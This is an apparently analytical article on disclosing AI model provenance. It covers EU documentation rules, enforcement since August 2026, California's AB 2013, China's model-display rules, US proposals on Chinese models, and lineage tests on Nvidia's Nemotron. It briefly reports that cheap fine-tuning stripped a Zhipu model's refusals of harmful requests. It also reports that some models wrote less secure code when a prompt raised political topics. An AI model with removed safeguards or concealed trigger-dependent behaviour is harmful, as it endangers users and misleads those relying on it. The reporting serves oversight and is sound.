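Downstream companies can learn more about a teacher model from the public summary. The Commission's template requires developers to name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data, and to link to its summary if there is one. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, developers have to provide only "information". One stated aim is to help companies find out whether others have used their models for distillation.

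S-Tutor's developer would therefore have to name C-Pro publicly. The requirement also covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so if Harvey were a provider, it would apply to the Kimi 2.6 model that Harvey used as a grader for Tenet. The requirement excludes models that only cleaned or enriched data. If someone else had published C-Pro's answers as a free dataset, S-Tutor's developer would list the dataset instead and might never mention C-Pro. The template has no field for a reused encoder.

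Published summaries have been less informative than the template was meant to make them. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives only the types of model that generated the data, which isn't enough if any of those models were general-purpose and on the market.

The guidelines help explain why Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" and the Swiss National AI Institute "N/A" under model dependencies. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Apertus's Instruct versions would be the same model as the plain versions rather than models derived from them. Anthropic's answer leaves open whether Opus 5 came from a new pre-training run or from one that had already produced an earlier Claude. The template's notice calls for a reference to the original model when a summary covers only later training, but a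 summary that covers all the training may not need one.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that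 ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (full statement in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk writes that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would restart the five-year time limit for fines after certain investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years. Under these rules, a developer that left a base model out of its documentation in 2026 could be fined well into the 2030s.

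Accounts of these requests mention security, copyright and incidents, but no dispute about a model's parents. A customer could start one, because the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream companies to complain about a provider's technical documentation, Yicai reports. If A's model isn't exempt and A refuses to tell D what A-Chat is based on, D can now report the refusal.

### California's AB 2013

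AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is more likely to cover D than the EU's rules for model providers are. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians, and a company that substantially modifies one, for instance by fine-tuning it, counts as a developer regardless of how much compute it used. D would have to publish a high-level summary of its training datasets, including their sources or owners, and state whether it used synthetic data. But the law doesn't require D to name a base model or an encoder, and D could probably describe C-Pro's answers as synthetic data it generated itself. D could then comply without naming A, B or C, whereas a provider using the EU template would have to name at least A-Chat and C-Pro.

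## Disclosure by national origin in China and the United States

China requires AI apps to show users which model they run on. In November 2026, American officials were discussing a rule that would make companies say publicly whether they use Chinese models. Ordinary users would see both notices, whereas the EU's Model Documentation Form goes only to authorities and downstream companies.

### China's filing and display rules

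In China, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file or register it through the local internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explains in its 20 November notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that providers normally file their services with it. If an app directly calls a model already on file, for instance by sending users' questions to that model's servers, the provider registers the app with the local regulator instead.

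An app built on another company's model therefore qualifies for registration only if that model has been filed. A provider that used an unfiled model would presumably have to file the whole service itself, though the notice does not ban unfiled models outright.

Once an app is available, its provider must state which filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product's information page. The statement must include the model's name and its filing or launch number.

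At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals had risen to 1,245 and 955. Registered apps made up 43% of new entries in 2025 and 63% in September and October 2026. Either more companies are building directly on other companies' models, or more of those that do so are registering.

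There is little evidence on how many providers comply. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first stage of a regulatory campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products. That is over six times the number of entries on the register, so most of these products probably had no entry, though some may not have needed one. The figure doesn't show how many failed to display a model's name. Anyone could estimate compliance better by checking a sample of the 955 registered apps to see what share display it.

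If D offered its repair assistant in China and passed customers' questions to a filed version of A-Chat, customers would see A-Chat's name and number. That is at least step 3 on the five-step scale, or step 4 if A filed each release separately. But D actually fine-tuned A-Chat, so its assistant may no longer count as directly calling A's model. If D filed the assistant as its own service, customers might see only D's name for it. The display rule seems to work best for companies that haven't changed the model they use.

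### The American plan

The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose 18 November report The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models through a "name and shame" campaign, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, or whether it would go through formal rulemaking if it did.

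Reuters named Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, as a company the rule would cover. Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese open-source models, through American service providers that kept its data separate. That arrangement addresses the worry that customers' data might reach China, but Airbnb didn't name the models in its statement, so the disclosure is only step 2 on the scale. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances".

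Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the discussions. A fuller copy of the Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), quotes him calling disclosure "an important step". He added that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. The report also mentions that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A rule that applied only to companies would not cover that use.

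### What three companies told Congress

Two days later Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry covered the models' origins and training, possible distillation from American models, and how companies obtain them, according to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

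The committees began by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, in April 2026, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's foreword to the report, staff reviewed documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their experience can't show how common Chinese models are in American business.

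Airbnb said it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

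DoorDash engineers had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese companies. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

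Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an investigator couldn't find their use of Chinese models by looking for payments to China. Anysphere's case was different because it sold its Kimi-based model under its own name.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want a standard for recording models' provenance and an AI bill of materials, and they would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. The bill of materials is meant to help buyers identify the models behind a product. If the standard required exact versions and hashes, buyers would learn much more from it than from a notice about Chinese models on a company's website.

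Some American rules already depend on a model's origin. In July 2026 CNBC reported, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, that some government departments had banned Chinese models but that companies were free to use them. Suppliers to those departments must find out where their models came from, but the bans don't require them to tell the public. California's AB 2013 doesn't require developers to name a base model. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairmen's proposal for a new provenance standard suggests that they thought existing rules were insufficient.

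### What a country label can answer

A country label is useful for judging dependence on foreign suppliers. According to an article in Lawfare, the most important contest is over which countries' models become the base for everyone else's work. The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, since DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately and a developer can't take back weights that someone has already downloaded. But Chinese developers can change the licences for later versions, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would matter to a company that relies on updates.

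The country label is much less useful for judging safety. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' example of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which went from refusing roughly 95% of harmful requests to refusing between 3% and 6% after further work that cost an estimated $4,400. The original and the altered copy would have the same label. The committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A customer would need to know the exact version of its model to tell whether this finding applied, and would need to test the finished product to tell whether the weakness had survived fine-tuning.

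### Which country a model comes from

The fuller Reuters report lists Nvidia's Nemotron among American open-weight models. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, sort 46 Nemotron models by their documented base. Of these, 27 started from Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from Nvidia's own. Labelling the models by their starting weights instead of their publisher would change 27 of them from American to Chinese.

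The table shows how three possible rules would classify four models. The entries on computing power are estimates, and the one for Composer 2 relies on Cursor's own figure.

| Model | Publisher | Starting weights | Most of the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer 2 | United States | China | United States |
| Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | United States | China | Probably China |
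| DeepSeek's R1 student built on Llama | China | United States | Probably United States |
| Naver's SEED 32B Think | South Korea | South Korea; China for the vision encoder | Probably South Korea |

A rule based on compute would also need a threshold. Cursor says its own share of the compute was about 75% for Composer 2 and 85% for Composer 2.5. With a threshold of 80%, Composer 2 would count as Chinese and Composer 2.5 as American, although both started from the same Kimi weights. South Korea's science ministry instead judged Naver's vision encoder by its origin, so no amount of further training could make up for starting from Alibaba's weights.

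Teacher models also make classification harder. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, including for models that didn't start from Qwen weights. If training on a foreign model's answers counted toward national origin, some of the models Nvidia built from its own weights might need a Chinese label. Several Chinese models would also be partly American if the American agencies' distillation accusations are true.

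Chang and colleagues tested whether a Qwen base remains detectable after Nvidia's training. They used Cisco's method, which compares weights, and VAIL's, which compares the probabilities that models assign to possible next tokens. For each Nemotron model, they ranked the other models in the method's catalogue by similarity and calculated what share of the closest ones belonged to the Qwen family. They used the closest 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the closest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

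| Nemotron models' starting weights | Qwen share of closest models, Cisco | Qwen share of closest models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from Nvidia's documentation. With VAIL's method, the models built on Nvidia's own weights also resemble Qwen more than the catalogue average. Training on Qwen's answers could explain this, but so could differences between the catalogues or chance.

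These averages aren't enough to classify an individual model. In VAIL's test, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% among the Nemotron models that started from Qwen, and from 1% to 38% among those built on Nvidia's own weights. A regulator that relied on the score alone would therefore misclassify some models at any cut-off.

Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence a customer needs depends on the risk. To judge whether a foreign company could receive data or switch off a service, the customer needs to know who hosts and updates the model. To check for inherited weaknesses, the customer needs information about the model's weights and training, followed by tests. The publisher's country matters directly for sanctions and some purchasing rules. Cisco and VAIL both develop tools for examining models, so they stand to benefit from more detailed checks, but the Nemotron examples support the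 distinction without those tools.

### Enforcement and concealment

Supporters of a country label can reply that it is easier to enforce than a full record. A company answers only one question, and an inspector who finds a single Chinese model can show that an answer of "none" was false. Lineage tests also tend to identify a model's family more reliably than its exact release. The enforcement advantage would shrink if the rule covered derived models, because the government would then have to decide how much retraining changes a model's nationality.

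Outsiders would still struggle to check many of the answers. Airbnb's summarising model runs inside its support system, so a researcher can't send it test questions. The committees learned about the model from documents and briefings Airbnb gave them. Without inspections or penalties, the government would mostly have to trust what companies posted.

A simple question can still get a specific answer. A company that knows it uses a Chinese model usually knows which one, because its engineers chose a particular file or service. DoorDash counted its 25 model families, so it could probably have published their names. China's numbered register has a practical advantage because a regulator can look up the number an app displays.

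The "name and shame" purpose also gives companies a reason to hide what they use. If only the publisher's country counted, Airbnb could replace Qwen with an American model built on Qwen and truthfully report that it had stopped using Chinese models. A company could also buy a product whose supplier doesn't name the base model. The chairmen themselves warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

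Nobody has measured how companies would respond to such a rule. Cursor's silence about Kimi shows that a company may omit a Chinese base model even without one, though Cursor never said that the model's nationality was the reason. Penalties for false statements would make concealment riskier. Officials could also reduce the stigma by requiring every company to list the exact version of every model it uses, regardless of origin. Anyone concerned about Chinese models could still find them there.
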